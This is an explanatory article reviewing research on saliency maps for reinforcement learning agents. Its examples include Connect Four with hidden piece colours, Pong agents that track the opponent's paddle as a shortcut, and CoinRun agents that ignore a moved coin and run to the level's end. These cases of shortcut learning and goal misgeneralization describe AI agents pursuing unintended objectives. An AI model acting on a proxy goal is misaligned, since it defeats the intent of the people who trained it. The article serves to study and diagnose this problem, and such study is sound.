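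Each method identifies the part of the input that matters for a particular output under a particular kind of change. Huber and colleagues conclude that none identifies the most relevant part in general. In Pac-Man, black squares delete objects reasonably well because the background is black, but grey squares don't delete anything.

They also warn against adjusting a method until its maps look reasonable. They tried 4,918 combinations of settings and kept the ones that did well on the insertion test and took no more than three seconds per map. This is more objective than judging by eye, but they later used the same kind of test for the comparison. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast scans, still lists the size of the hidden patches, what replaces them and the choice of output as factors that affect such tests.

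### Connect Four with hidden colours

Much of the trouble comes from showing a network pictures unlike any it was trained on. *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning* (Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta, 2022) describes an extreme case, in which a program searched a photograph of a bird for the smallest set of pixels that would keep the label "bird" when random noise replaced the rest. The selected pixels formed the outline of a bird's head that was not in the photograph. Although the set passed the test extremely well, it explained nothing about the original picture.

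To solve this, they trained an agent on incomplete information from the start. They used Connect Four, in which two players drop coloured pieces into seven columns and try to line up four of their own. The network received three grids, which marked one player's pieces, the other player's pieces and the empty squares. They hid a piece's colour by erasing the piece from the first two grids. The third grid still showed that the square was occupied, so the agent could find a legal move. During training, they hid the colours of up to half the pieces at random.

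They then held a tournament between attribution methods. On each turn, the network receives the full board and picks a move, and a method scores the pieces by their importance for that move. The same network then picks again with only the colours of the top-scoring half of the pieces visible. If the method has identified useful pieces, the agent should still play well. Each pair of methods played 1,000 games, with a draw counting as half a win.

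| Method that chose the visible colours | Win rate against random choice | Win rate against a player with all the colours |
|---|---|---|
| DeepShap | 87.1% | 26.3% |
| Guided Backpropagation | 86.1% | 25.4% |
| Direct search for a sufficient set | 84.8% | 29.4% |
| Plain gradient | 81.9% | 21.7% |
| LRP | 81.0% | 16.7% |
| DeepTaylor | 80.5% | 22.6% |
| SmoothGrad | 67.6% | 11.3% |

DeepShap approximates Shapley values, DeepTaylor is related to LRP, and SmoothGrad averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input. Wäldchen and colleagues report that all seven methods clearly beat random choice, so the scores contain information about which pieces are useful. This is much better evidence than the noise results from Atari, because the agent had practised with boards of this kind.

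The tournament result is still evidence about usefulness. A simple rule such as "show the pieces closest to the chosen column" might also win many games without using the network's internals. The tournament included random choice but no rule like this, so it is hard to say how much of the success depends on following the network.

Wäldchen and colleagues also tested more directly whether the methods identified the agent's reasons. They collected 500 boards on which the agent was at least 90% sure of a winning move, and checked whether each method's three top-scoring pieces were the ones that the move would complete into a line of four. DeepShap and Guided Backpropagation did well again. The direct search, which had matched them in the tournament, often chose pieces that suggested the right move for a different reason, which shows that information sufficient to produce a move is not always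 the information the agent used.

Guided Backpropagation did well in both tests, although Adebayo and colleagues had found that its maps don't depend on the weights of image networks. Both results can be right, because Connect Four boards have none of the outlines that dominate the method's maps of photographs. This is a good reason not to assume that a method that is faithful in one setting will be faithful in another.

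The approach also tests a different and weaker agent, so it can't directly check a map of an agent trained on full boards. With all the colours visible, the agent trained on partial information beat a search program in 66% of games, compared with 93.6% for the agent trained on full boards. Wäldchen and colleagues also say that the approach so far works only for certain abstract games, in which hiding a colour doesn't affect which moves are legal.

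### What would count as ground truth?

Ground truth here means knowing, from a source other than the saliency map, how a system produced an output. The winning line in Connect Four only approximates this. Under the rules, the three pieces already in the line make the move a win, and the network presumably uses them, but nobody has traced this through its weights.

In the rebuilt Atari console of Maier and colleagues, researchers can inspect the program on the cartridge, all 128 bytes of memory and the steps that draw each pixel. This shows how the console works, rather than how an agent's network does. In a 2017 precedent from neuroscience, Jonas and Kording applied standard methods for studying brains to a simulated chip of the same family as the console's processor. They found patterns that looked meaningful, but the methods did not reveal how the chip was organised.

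In Space Invaders, pushing the joystick to the right moves the cannon to the right. Maier and colleagues computed the plain gradient of the screen with respect to the joystick signal and found that it was zero everywhere. A map based on this gradient would suggest that the joystick has no effect. The gradient is zero because the console stores the cannon's position as a whole number of pixels, and a slight change in the signal doesn't alter that number.

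They then replaced the jump from one pixel to the next with a smooth transition. The new gradient fell entirely on the edges of the cannon. Working backwards from the cannon's movement gave +35.7 for right, −35.7 for left and 0 for up and down, which matches the controls. This success is partly built in, since they applied the smoothing to the cannon's position and so already knew where the gradient had to pass. The plain gradient's failure is more instructive, because its map was blank even though the cause was real and obvious.

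None of this explains how an agent chooses its moves, because the agent's network is as opaque as before. Maier and colleagues state that they neither study a trained agent nor rank attribution methods.

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) prove that even complete knowledge of a system would not settle which map of it is best. Their proof uses a function of four on/off inputs. With all four on, the output is 20. Switching off only the first input lowers the output by 12, only the second by 3, only the third by 2, and only the fourth by 1. They compare three explanations, each of which scores every input.

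| Scores for inputs 1 to 4 | Error in predicting the effect of single removals | Output lost if only the top two inputs stay on | Output lost if the top two inputs are off |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 12, 3, 2, 1 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| B: 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| C: 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | 19 |
| Better if | low | low | high |

Explanation A is best by the first criterion, B by the second and C by the third. The first and third criteria rank the three explanations in reverse order. This can happen because the function's inputs work in combination. Input 1 has by far the largest effect when it alone is switched off, but the output is only 1 with only inputs 1 and 2 on, compared with 6 with only inputs 3 and 4 on.

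Shanklin and colleagues built this example to show that such reversals can happen, so it doesn't show how common they are. However, one does occur in the Pac-Man results. For the Q-value, black occlusion beats grey by 3.08 to 0.32 in one insertion test and loses by 0.54 to 2.98 in the other. The researchers argue that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement until someone specifies the explanation's claim about the model, and that the test must be chosen to suit the intended use.

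## Pong: which objects an agent relies on, and how training changes it

In Atari's Pong, the opponent's paddle is programmed to move up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below, so it follows the ball's height with a small delay. In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames, and found a correlation of 0.996. An agent could therefore play well by lining up its own paddle with the opponent's. Their agents depended heavily on this shortcut, and nothing in the saliency maps had suggested a problem.

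### How the shortcut came to light

The saliency maps of the ordinary deep agents highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from agents that return the ball and try to send it past the opponent.

Delfosse and colleagues noticed the shortcut in a different kind of agent, which they call a SCoBot (Successive Concept Bottleneck agent). It chooses its moves from quantities that have names:

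1. A program reads the position, size and other properties of each object from the game's memory.
2. Fixed formulas turn these into relations, such as the vertical distance between two objects.
3. A small neural network learns by reinforcement to choose actions from these numbers.
4. Another algorithm converts the trained network into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions such as "is this distance greater than 15 pixels?"

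For any frame, a person can follow the path through the tree to the chosen action. In Pong, the path depended mainly on the vertical distance between the two paddles, and hardly on the ball. Delfosse and colleagues suggest that the opponent's paddle was a more reliable cue than the ball because the ball flickers.

The tree describes only the SCoBot, so the deep agents were tested separately by changing the game. In one version, the opponent plays as usual but is invisible. Both kinds of agent dropped to about the level of random play. The deep agents had averaged 16.4 in the normal game, where scores range from −21 to 21.

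Hiding the opponent also makes the screen unfamiliar, which could confuse an agent for other reasons. The other version, called "lazy enemy", draws everything normally. The opponent stands still after returning the ball and moves again once the agent has hit it, so its paddle gives no information about the ball when the agent needs it. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) made this version by overwriting the opponent's position in the game's memory. An agent trained with PPO scored 16.0 in normal Pong and −12.6 against the lazy enemy. PPO agents trained on the lazy version from the start scored 18.1, so the screen contains enough information to win it.

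These results show that the agents needed the opponent's paddle. They are weaker evidence that the agents ignored the ball. Random play scores about −20 against the lazy enemy, so the PPO agent still won some points. Hiding the ball would test more directly whether the agent used it.

Delfosse and colleagues fixed the SCoBot by deleting the opponent from its list of objects and retraining it. It then scored 17.5, compared with 17.2 before, which shows that an agent can master Pong without the opponent's position. The retrained SCoBot could also play against the invisible opponent, but this result is less informative. It was guaranteed, because an agent that never receives the opponent's position has the same input whether or not the opponent is visible.

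### Why a heatmap can't separate objects that move together

The saliency maps highlighted the opponent's paddle, and the agents did depend on it, although Delfosse and colleagues think their results call the faithfulness of saliency maps into question. The mistake was to assume how the agents used the paddle. A small calculation shows why even a perfect map would not have prevented this mistake.

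Suppose the agent moves its paddle to the height

t = w · (height of the ball) + (1 − w) · (height of the opponent's paddle).

In normal play the two heights are nearly equal, so t is nearly the same for every w. Training therefore does little to favor one value of w over another, and nobody can determine w by watching the agent play. The gradient of t is w with respect to the ball's height and 1 − w with respect to the paddle's. If w is 0.8, the ball gets 80% of the credit, and a viewer would surely conclude that the agent tracks the ball.

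If the opponent stops at height 40 while the ball arrives at height 100, the agent moves to 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 = 88. Its 16-pixel paddle covers heights 80 to 96, so it misses the ball. An agent with w = 0.3 moves to 58 and misses by much more. The map would be correct in both cases, but a viewer could not tell from the colours how large w must be for the agent to return the ball.

A map can also give an object too much importance. Another agent might use the opponent's paddle when it is visible and switch to the ball when it isn't. Its gradient map would show the paddle as more important than the ball, yet hiding the paddle would not hurt the agent's play. If the agent can act correctly with either object alone, as with the inputs of min(1, x1 + x2), blurring them one at a time leaves both dark on the map. This is one more possible reason for the dark ball in the "kill shot" videos. To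 find out which object a policy needs, an experimenter has to make the paddle and ball move differently and watch what the agent does.

Some researchers still use saliency maps to judge which objects an agent relies on. *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a strong Pong agent that constantly attends to the scoreboard and the opponent's paddle. It then presents a new agent, trained on partly masked recordings, and interprets the new agent's saliency map as showing a policy that tracks only the ball. This interpretation may well be right, and the new agent plays about as well as the old one. But an agent can play the normal game well with any value of w, so testing it against the lazy enemy would be a better check.

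### Easier games, lower scores

The same group has since extended the approach to many other games. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, describe more than 224 variations of 33 Atari games, most of them meant to be easier than the original. They argue that if an agent fails at an easier game, the difficulty of the task can't be the reason. Their results for Pong include six training algorithms, with no retraining on the new version:

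| Algorithm | Normal Pong | Lazy enemy |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| PPO | 18 | −15 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |

Five of the six collapse. IMPALA, an actor-critic method that collects experience on many machines at once, loses little, and the 95% intervals for its two scores overlap. So the shortcut is common but not inevitable. Blüml and colleagues suggest features of IMPALA's training that might explain this but haven't tested them. A useful next step would be to compare the saliency maps of the IMPALA agents with those of the other five, since the maps should differ if they can reveal the shortcut.

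Blüml and colleagues also recruited about 130 people online. Each person practised one of 15 games for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and a variation for another 15. Scores were higher on the variation in 13 of the games, including Pong. The variation always came last, so practice could explain some of the improvement, but the results at least suggest that the variations weren't harder for people.

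However, a game that is easier for people can still be unfamiliar to a network, and low scores in these games have several causes. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs towards her captured joey while monkeys attack her. When the monkeys and falling coconuts were removed, the PPO agent's score dropped from 13,525 to 0. But in the earlier HackAtari experiments, PPO also scored 0 when it was trained on the safe version. Agents in this game tend to earn their points by punching monkeys, so removing the monkeys removes that source of points. The score of 0 therefore reflects the agent's strategy and is not evidence that it misread the screen.

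In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, the PPO agent's score fell from 31 to 8 when all the cars stopped, but rose to 39 in a variation that stops the cars at the edge. Perhaps the agent got stuck behind stationary cars in the first variation, in which case the low score would be weak evidence that it needs to see cars move. Pong's lazy enemy is a better test than most because it breaks one specific correlation and an agent trained on it can win.

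*JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) describes the group's newest system, which rebuilds the games so that researchers can edit their rules directly. PPO agents trained on 15 of the rebuilt games again performed worse under most modifications. The researchers warn that some modifications change the objective or the best policy, which makes a lower score ambiguous. Training for 100 million steps takes less than an hour on one graphics processor, so researchers can now quickly check whether an agent can learn a variation at all.

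### Adding up saliency object by object

Beylier and colleagues use saliency maps with more discipline. They compute how much of the saliency falls on each object, rather than interpreting a few frames, and track how this changes during training. They also compare agents trained under different conditions, repeat the analysis with other saliency methods and test the agents' behaviour.

Their main method is LRP. They first pass the relevance back to the last hidden layer and keep the units that account for 90% of it. They then trace each of these units back to the pixels and add up the pixels of each object. The score of object o is

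h(o) = average over screens of Σₖ Rₖ · Rₖ(o),

where Rₖ is the relevance of unit k for the output and Rₖ(o) is the relevance that unit k passes to the object. For example, suppose two units have relevance 0.75 and 0.25. The first passes 0.8 to the ball and 0.2 to the bricks, and the second passes 0.4 and 0.6. The ball gets 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.7, and the bricks get 0.3.

They use the same 50 labelled screens throughout training, so any change in the scores comes from the network's weights and not from new pictures. This deals with a common complaint about saliency maps, that they merely trace whatever is on the screen. But it doesn't make the scores of different objects comparable. When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball in a version of Pong, the ball's share was already much larger before training, when the network had not learned to rely on anything.

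In the actor-critic agents, the critic also uses the last hidden layer, so an object with a large share does not necessarily affect the choice of action.

### Four algorithms in Breakout

The first study covers four Atari games and four algorithms, with ten agents for each combination. In Breakout, all the agents changed in a similar way at first. The shares of the bricks and the score display fell, and those of the ball and the paddle rose, before scores had noticeably improved. Later the algorithms diverged, and the bricks regained a large share in the DQN and QR-DQN agents, which were the ones that failed when the bricks changed colour.

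The algorithms differed consistently across the four games. On a scale from 0 (the algorithms' profiles are mixed together) to 1 (they are completely separate), the games scored between 0.80 and 0.93. The p-value was 0.01 for each game, the lowest possible with 99 random reshufflings. "Algorithm" here includes settings such as the learning rate, so the learning rule may not explain all of the difference.

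Beylier and colleagues suspected the size of the replay memory, the store of past experience that DQN and QR-DQN learn from repeatedly. They trained agents with memories of between 100 and 1,000,000 steps. The bricks' share rose from about 25% to about 60% with larger memories. DQN agents with small memories also coped better with recoloured bricks, though the effect was weaker for QR-DQN. Each configuration had only three agents, but this is some of the best evidence in the paper because changing one setting altered both the saliency and the behaviour in the expected direction.

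It also fits an earlier finding from *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, in which Lapuschkin and colleagues tracked the relevance of objects in Breakout while DQN agents trained. According to Beylier and colleagues, Lapuschkin's team linked the emergence of the agents' strategies to the size of the replay memory and the depth of the network.

However, changing the colour of the bricks doesn't always have a detectable effect on a DQN agent's score. When Blüml and colleagues turned all the bricks red, their DQN agent's score went from 123 to 144, which is not a detectable change, while their i-DQN agent's score fell from 259 to 103. This may have been a milder change than the one Beylier and colleagues made, because one row of bricks is already red and the network receives the picture in grey. When Blüml and colleagues turned the ball and paddle red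 instead, the DQN agent scored 4, and a PPO agent's score fell from 391 to 4.

The choice of saliency method mattered too. All four methods that Beylier and colleagues tried gave the bricks a large share of the saliency in the DQN and QR-DQN agents. But SmoothGrad also gave the bricks a larger share than the other methods did in the A2C and PPO agents. Those two agents weren't fragile, though someone who had used only SmoothGrad might have expected them to be.

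### Pong with two balls

For the second study, Beylier and colleagues wrote their own Pong so that they could change the rewards. They trained agents with the A2C algorithm on three versions:

| Version | First ball | Second ball |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | +1 for getting it past the opponent, −1 for missing it | None |
| Distractor | Same | No reward |
| Dual | Same | +1 for hitting it, −1 for missing it |

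In all three versions, saliency was highest on the displayed scores early in training, then shifted to the moving balls, then to the opponent's paddle and finally to the agent's own paddle. This last shift coincided with better play. By the end, the first ball had the larger share of saliency in the distractor version and the second ball in the dual version. The profiles of the two groups of 50 agents were almost completely separate (0.97 on the same scale).

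Beylier and colleagues then gave 20 trained agents from each version 100 trials in which an agent could reach either ball but not both. The agents most often went for the ball with the larger share of saliency. Agents trained with the distractor still sometimes went for the worthless ball, which had also kept some saliency. When the researchers swapped the balls' colours, the agents' preferences stayed the same.

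The saliency profiles predicted a choice that the researchers could observe, which most saliency maps have not done. The explanation for the choice is less certain, because the two-ball versions differ in more than their rewards. The second ball bounces off the opponent's paddle in the distractor version but passes through it in the dual version.

The opponent is a bigger problem. Beylier and colleagues programmed it to stay level with the first ball, so its paddle is a perfect substitute for that ball, as in the original Pong. An agent that followed the opponent's paddle would also end up at the first ball, and if the opponent moved the same way during the trials, the agent would appear to prefer that ball. Swapping the colours wouldn't reveal this. The agents in the dual version preferred the second ball, so they can't have relied on the opponent's paddle alone, but a lazy opponent would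 be a useful addition to the test for the other versions.

### A simulated arm

The third study uses a simulated human arm with 26 muscles and five joints, controlled by PPO agents. The agents receive images and proprioception, the body's sense of itself, which includes joint angles and speeds. In one task, the arm uses a joystick to park a remote-controlled car. Saliency shifted towards proprioception while the arm was learning to reach the joystick, then towards vision as the reward came to depend on parking the car.

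In the other task, a display shows a colour and the arm has four seconds to press the matching button. Here proprioception had the larger share of the saliency. Beylier and colleagues suspected that the agents had learned where the buttons were and could press them without seeing them, so they trained new agents on a version in which the buttons moved by 10 centimetres at random. As they expected, the buttons had a larger share of the saliency in these agents (p = 0.009, with ten agents in each group).

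This supports their explanation less than it seems. The agents with moving buttons hardly learned the task, scoring −4.5 on average compared with 76.4 for the others, so the two groups differ in skill as well as in what they had to learn. Gradient maps showed a difference in the same direction, but the statistical test was inconclusive. A more direct test would be to move the buttons for agents trained with fixed ones. If those agents reached for the old positions, that would show they were relying on memory of where the buttons had been.

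### Comparison with human gaze

Another way to check a map is to compare it with where people look. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) compared perturbation maps for PPO agents in Atari games with human gaze. According to Beylier and colleagues' summary, the maps became more like human gaze during training, and this was associated with better scores.

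One would expect some of this even if people and agents play quite differently. Both the similarity and the scores rise during training, and a person's eyes and an agent's saliency would both naturally end up on the objects that matter in a game. In Pong, a person watches the ball and glances at the two paddles. The agents that failed against the lazy enemy had saliency maps that highlighted the same three objects.

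## CoinRun: a highlighted coin that the agent does not pursue

In Pong, the ball and the opponent's paddle moved together, so we could not tell from an agent's good play which of them it needed. CoinRun raises the same problem about the agent's goal. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced this platform game to measure how well agents cope with levels they have never seen. A program generates the levels, so there are always new ones. The player starts at the far left of a level and must get past enemies, buzzsaws and lava pits to reach a single coin at the far right. The coin is the only reward. A level ends when the player dies or collects the coin, or after 1,000 time steps.

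In 2020, Jacob Hilton and colleagues published an unusually thorough study of one CoinRun agent. Their saliency maps showed that seeing the coin raised the agent's estimate of its future reward. In 2021, another team moved the coin, and the agent ran past it.

### One picture, ten outputs

The agent's network receives a colour picture of 64 by 64 pixels, centred on the player. The network has no memory, so the game shows the player's horizontal and vertical speed as shades of grey in two small squares in the picture's top left corner. The actor and critic share all seven layers, five of which are convolutional. The last layer has ten outputs, nine for the actor's action scores and one for the critic's value.

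Hilton and colleagues trained the network with PPO for about two billion steps, after which it failed about one level in 200. Since the coin is the only reward, the critic's value is the probability that the agent will get the coin, discounted by a factor of 0.999 for each step it takes. If the agent is certain to reach the coin in 100 steps, the value should be 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 0.90.

### From channels to coins and buzzsaws

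Most of the maps so far score pixels, but Hilton and colleagues applied integrated gradients to the third convolutional layer, using a layer of zeros as the baseline instead of a black picture. This layer has 32 channels, each a grid that records where one pattern occurs, so every position gets 32 scores. A positive score means that the activation raises the critic's value (good news), and a negative score means that it lowers the value (bad news).

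Thirty-two overlapping maps are too many to read at once, so the researchers grouped the channels with non-negative matrix factorization, which approximates a large collection of score lists as sums of a few recurring patterns. Two channels that nearly always score together, for instance, end up in the same pattern. Here, most patterns consisted almost entirely of one channel. The researchers looked at the pieces of game frames that activated each pattern most strongly and gave it a label, such as "coin" or "enemy moving left". The finished interface plays back a game with a differently coloured circle for each kind of object.

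A viewer can therefore see which detector responded at a spot and whether it raised or lowered the value, which a blur map does not show. The labels are less exact than they look, though, because the same channel can detect different things in different parts of the screen. The pattern for coins, for example, also responded strongly to the horizontal speed square when that square was white, meaning the player was running right at full speed.

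### Failures and hallucinations

Hilton and colleagues used the interface to examine some of the rare levels the agent failed. In one, a moving enemy briefly hid a buzzsaw while the player was in the air. The player drifted too far right, and the buzzsaw reappeared too late to avoid. In another, the agent pressed down just before a jump and stepped off a box onto an enemy. The researchers think many failures come from the agent's lack of memory, often combined with an unlucky random choice of action. They picked these examples by hand and do not report replaying the first level with the buzzsaw in view, so the diagnoses are plausible but untested.

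They also searched for moments when the outcome of an action differed sharply from the critic's prediction. At one such moment, the value jumped from 95% to 98% for a single step. The interface showed that the network had detected a coin where there was only a curved yellow-brown background shape next to a wall. At another moment, the value fell from 94% to 85% because the grey-blue player, crouching against a mottled background, had activated the buzzsaw detector. Both episodes were too short to affect play.

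Explaining these "hallucinations" is a good use of a map, because the jump in value needed explaining and the explanation concerned only what the critic had responded to. But the map was harder to read in such frames. In the buzzsaw case, most of the patterns had a lot of both positive and negative attribution, and Hilton and colleagues had no good explanation for this.

### Blinding the agent to buzzsaws

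To test the labels, Hilton and colleagues edited the network. If the buzzsaw label was right, cutting off that pattern should make the agent run into buzzsaws and leave its other skills alone. They multiplied the weights of the next layer by

P = I − vvᵀ / ‖v‖²

where v is the buzzsaw pattern, a list of 32 numbers, and I is the identity matrix. This removes whatever part of the layer's activity lies along v and keeps the rest. Because v was close to a single channel, the edit nearly amounted to disconnecting that channel. They made a second edited network in the same way for enemies moving left, and tested each version on 10,000 levels.

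| Version | Levels failed at a buzzsaw | At an enemy moving left | At an enemy moving right | Several causes or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw pattern removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy pattern removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original network, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

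Removing the buzzsaw pattern made deaths at buzzsaws about 34 times as common and had no measurable effect on other deaths. Removing the other pattern mainly caused collisions with enemies moving left, but also some with enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can turn round. This is far stronger evidence than a map that looks sensible, because the label led to a testable prediction about behaviour. It also shows that the actor uses the buzzsaw pattern, although the researchers had found it through the critic.

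The last row shows what the interface missed. When the game did not draw the buzzsaws at all, the original network failed at them in 32.20% of levels. If the edit had removed all the network's information about buzzsaws, the edited agent should have failed about as often. Its failure rate rose by only 12.39 percentage points, about 39% of the possible 31.83. Hilton and colleagues briefly tried repeating the edit, but could not get past about 50% without damaging other abilities. They conclude that the network has other ways to detect buzzsaws. The network has no connections that skip layers, so the remaining information must pass through the same layer in some other form. A buzzsaw with no circle on it might therefore still affect the agent's jump.

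They edited out two hazards but do not report editing out the coin. Doing so might have shown whether the agent pursues the coin, since an agent that only runs right and dodges hazards would finish nearly as many ordinary levels without detecting it.

### Varied levels, one fixed rule

Hilton and colleagues also tested how the number of training levels affects whether people can interpret a network's features. They trained two agents at each of several numbers of levels, from 100 to 100,000, and two researchers judged whether each agent's features were interpretable. With 100 training levels, the agents completed 62% to 64% of new levels, and the researchers rated between 4% and 53% of the features as interpretable. With 100,000, the agents completed about 99%, and the ratings were between 70% and 96%. In an agent trained on 100 levels, the important features responded to irrelevant background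 objects, and the value rose smoothly through the level, as if the network had memorised how many steps were left.

"Understanding RL Vision" suggests that interpretable features tend to appear for the things that vary in training. This idea is described in the paper as "highly unproven", and the people judging interpretability could partly guess how many levels an agent had trained on. But the idea fits CoinRun, where the layout of hazards and platforms varies and the network has clear detectors for them. The coin is always at the end of the level.

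### Moving the coin

Koch, Langosco and colleagues changed that rule in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), which appeared in revised form in 2022 as *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents with PPO on 100,000 ordinary levels for 200 million steps, then tested them on new levels with the coin in a random reachable place. The agents still jumped and dodged competently. They collected the coin if they happened to run into it, but otherwise they generally ignored it and went on to the end of the level. The team also tested the model that Hilton and colleagues had published, and it behaved the same way.

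Koch and colleagues describe this as a failure of the agent's objective rather than of its abilities. They use "objective" to mean a description of a goal that helps predict what the agent does, and they do not assume that the network stores the goal anywhere.

How often an agent gets the coin is a poor measure of whether it pursues the coin. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the test on 50,000 levels, and their standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of them. A simple program that cycled through moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right, without using the picture, got it in 55.50%. With so many levels, the gap is too large to be chance, but the researchers suggest that the trained agent did better because it avoided monsters and lava. They also show the agent jumping against the end wall with the coin in view behind it. The paper presents an algorithm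 from their own company, Aligned AI, that uses pictures from the altered levels to propose two possible goals, the coin and the right-hand end. After a person chose between them, the new agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

To test how much training variety prevents the failure, Koch and colleagues trained agents with the coin in a random place in 0, 1, 2, 5 or 10% of levels. The more often its position varied in training, the less often the agents ran past it to the end. Going by their graph, random placement in just 2% of levels cut these failures to about a third. But the agents died or got stuck more often, possibly because going after a coin in an awkward place is riskier than running past it.

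An independent replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) also found that agents trained on ordinary levels typically ignored a coin in the middle. Agents trained with coins placed anywhere in the last 20% of the level collected coins anywhere. So to learn to pursue coins, an agent needs levels where running to the end doesn't guarantee getting the coin, but it doesn't need to see coins in every position.

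### How a map can be right about a coin that the agent ignores

Hilton and colleagues had already noticed the underlying difficulty. Their maps usually gave coins a positive score, but some scores had a surprising sign. One buzzsaw, for example, scored positive in one spot and negative right beside it. Their best guess was that training doesn't determine such details when two things always appear together. Every level ends with both a coin and a long wall. If the value estimate should rise by 2% when the end comes into view, the network could produce that rise either by adding 1% for the coin and 1% for the wall, or by adding 3% for the coin and subtracting 1% for the wall.

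The table extends their example with two more rules that fit equally well. The map scores are the integrated gradients for an ordinary level, using a view with neither object as the baseline.

| Rule | Map score for coin | Map score for wall | Change in value, coin alone | Change in value, wall alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add 1 for the coin and 1 for the wall | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Add 3 for the coin, subtract 1 for the wall | 3 | −1 | 3 | −1 |
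| Add 2 for the wall, ignore the coin | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Add 2 only if both are in view | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first and last rules have identical maps, but under the last rule the coin has no value once it is away from the wall. We therefore can't infer from a positive score for the coin in ordinary levels what the critic will output when someone moves the coin.

The map also concerned the critic, which predicts how much reward the agent will get if it keeps acting as it does. The actor chooses the moves. An agent that only runs right and jumps over hazards will still reach the coin in an ordinary level, so reward is near when a coin comes into view. An accurate critic should then raise its estimate, and a faithful map of the critic should show that the coin raised it, even if the coin affects none of the agent's moves. Readers can easily mistake this for evidence that the agent wants the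 coin.

### Maps of the altered levels

The team that moved the coin used Hilton's tools to examine the altered levels and found that the coin mostly lost its positive attribution there. If it had kept that attribution, one could have said that the critic valued the coin and the actor ignored it. The clear coin detector also disappeared. Several patterns now responded to coins, and some of these also responded to buzzsaws or coloured ground. The team called these results "somewhat inconclusive". The network's response to the coin seemed to depend on the coin's surroundings.

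They got a clearer result by plotting the critic's value through one game in an altered level. The value may have risen slightly at the coin, but it rose far more when the end wall came into view. Koch and colleagues likewise found large scores for the end wall, and only occasionally for the coin, in plain gradient maps of their own agent. They found the signs of these scores hard to understand, so they ignored them. They also warn that the coin might still matter somewhat to the critic.

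The wall may not be the actor's goal either. Koch and colleagues suspect that training favoured going to the end of the level because "move as far right as possible" is such a simple rule. If so, the critic learned that the wall predicts reward, but the actor learned to go right whether or not there is a wall. Even a perfect map of the critic that highlighted the wall would then suggest the wrong goal for the actor.

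Hilton accepted the main finding and wrote that there was "no doubt" that the agent was best described as trying to get to the end of the level. The objections concerned the maps of the altered levels:

- The game exists in two versions. Hilton's model had trained on the original, but the altered levels came from the later version in Procgen, a collection of generated games, which lacks the grey speed squares. The pictures were therefore even less familiar to the model than the team had realised.
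- The team used the altered levels both to choose the important patterns and to score them. The old coin pattern might still have had some positive attribution, but too little to make the selection.
- A lower score for the coin could mean that its detector responded less, or that later layers gave the detector less weight. Hilton thought it was probably a mixture.
- The labels come from the most extreme examples. A pattern that responds only a little to coins can still have coins in most of its examples. One pattern in Hilton's own interface had buzzsaws in all its examples, yet often responded to platforms without any.

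These objections weaken the claim that the coin stopped mattering to Hilton's critic. They do not affect the finding about behaviour, because the other team's agents trained and played on the same version of the game and also ignored the coin. Hilton suggested choosing the patterns in ordinary levels and then scoring them in the altered ones, which would show whether the critic ignores the coin or the selection step leaves it out.

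In ordinary training levels, the coin is always at the right-hand end, so it never appears in the left half of the picture. It does appear there once the agent has passed a moved coin, and the agent's failure to turn back could be partly because the network doesn't detect it in that position. A saliency map of the actor would help here, for instance one that scores the coin's effect on "left" minus "right". Deleting the coin from the same frame and comparing the agent's moves would be better still.

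### What the actor and critic need to know

*Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out that a critic generally needs more information about the particular level to estimate the value accurately than an actor needs to choose the best action. In CoinRun, the right move at the edge of a pit is to jump, whether the coin is ten steps away or two hundred. The value differs in the two cases, so the critic benefits from any sign of how much of the level is left.

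Garcin, McInroe and colleagues (2025) measured this difference in *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning*. They gave the actor and critic separate networks, trained them with PPO on Procgen games, and estimated how much information each network's internal features contained about various things. The table compares these features with those of a shared network.

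| Information in the features | Actor's network | Critic's network |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level this is | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |
| Which action the agent took between two frames | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two frames are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The actor's features held more information about actions, and the critic's held more about the level and how the game unfolds. The separation isn't complete, since both held more information about value than the shared network did. The CoinRun agents of both earlier teams had shared networks, so the actor and critic could both use the buzzsaw pattern. But even in a shared network, the actor and critic have separate final weights, so a feature can affect one output strongly and the other hardly at all.

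### Colours, keys and cheese

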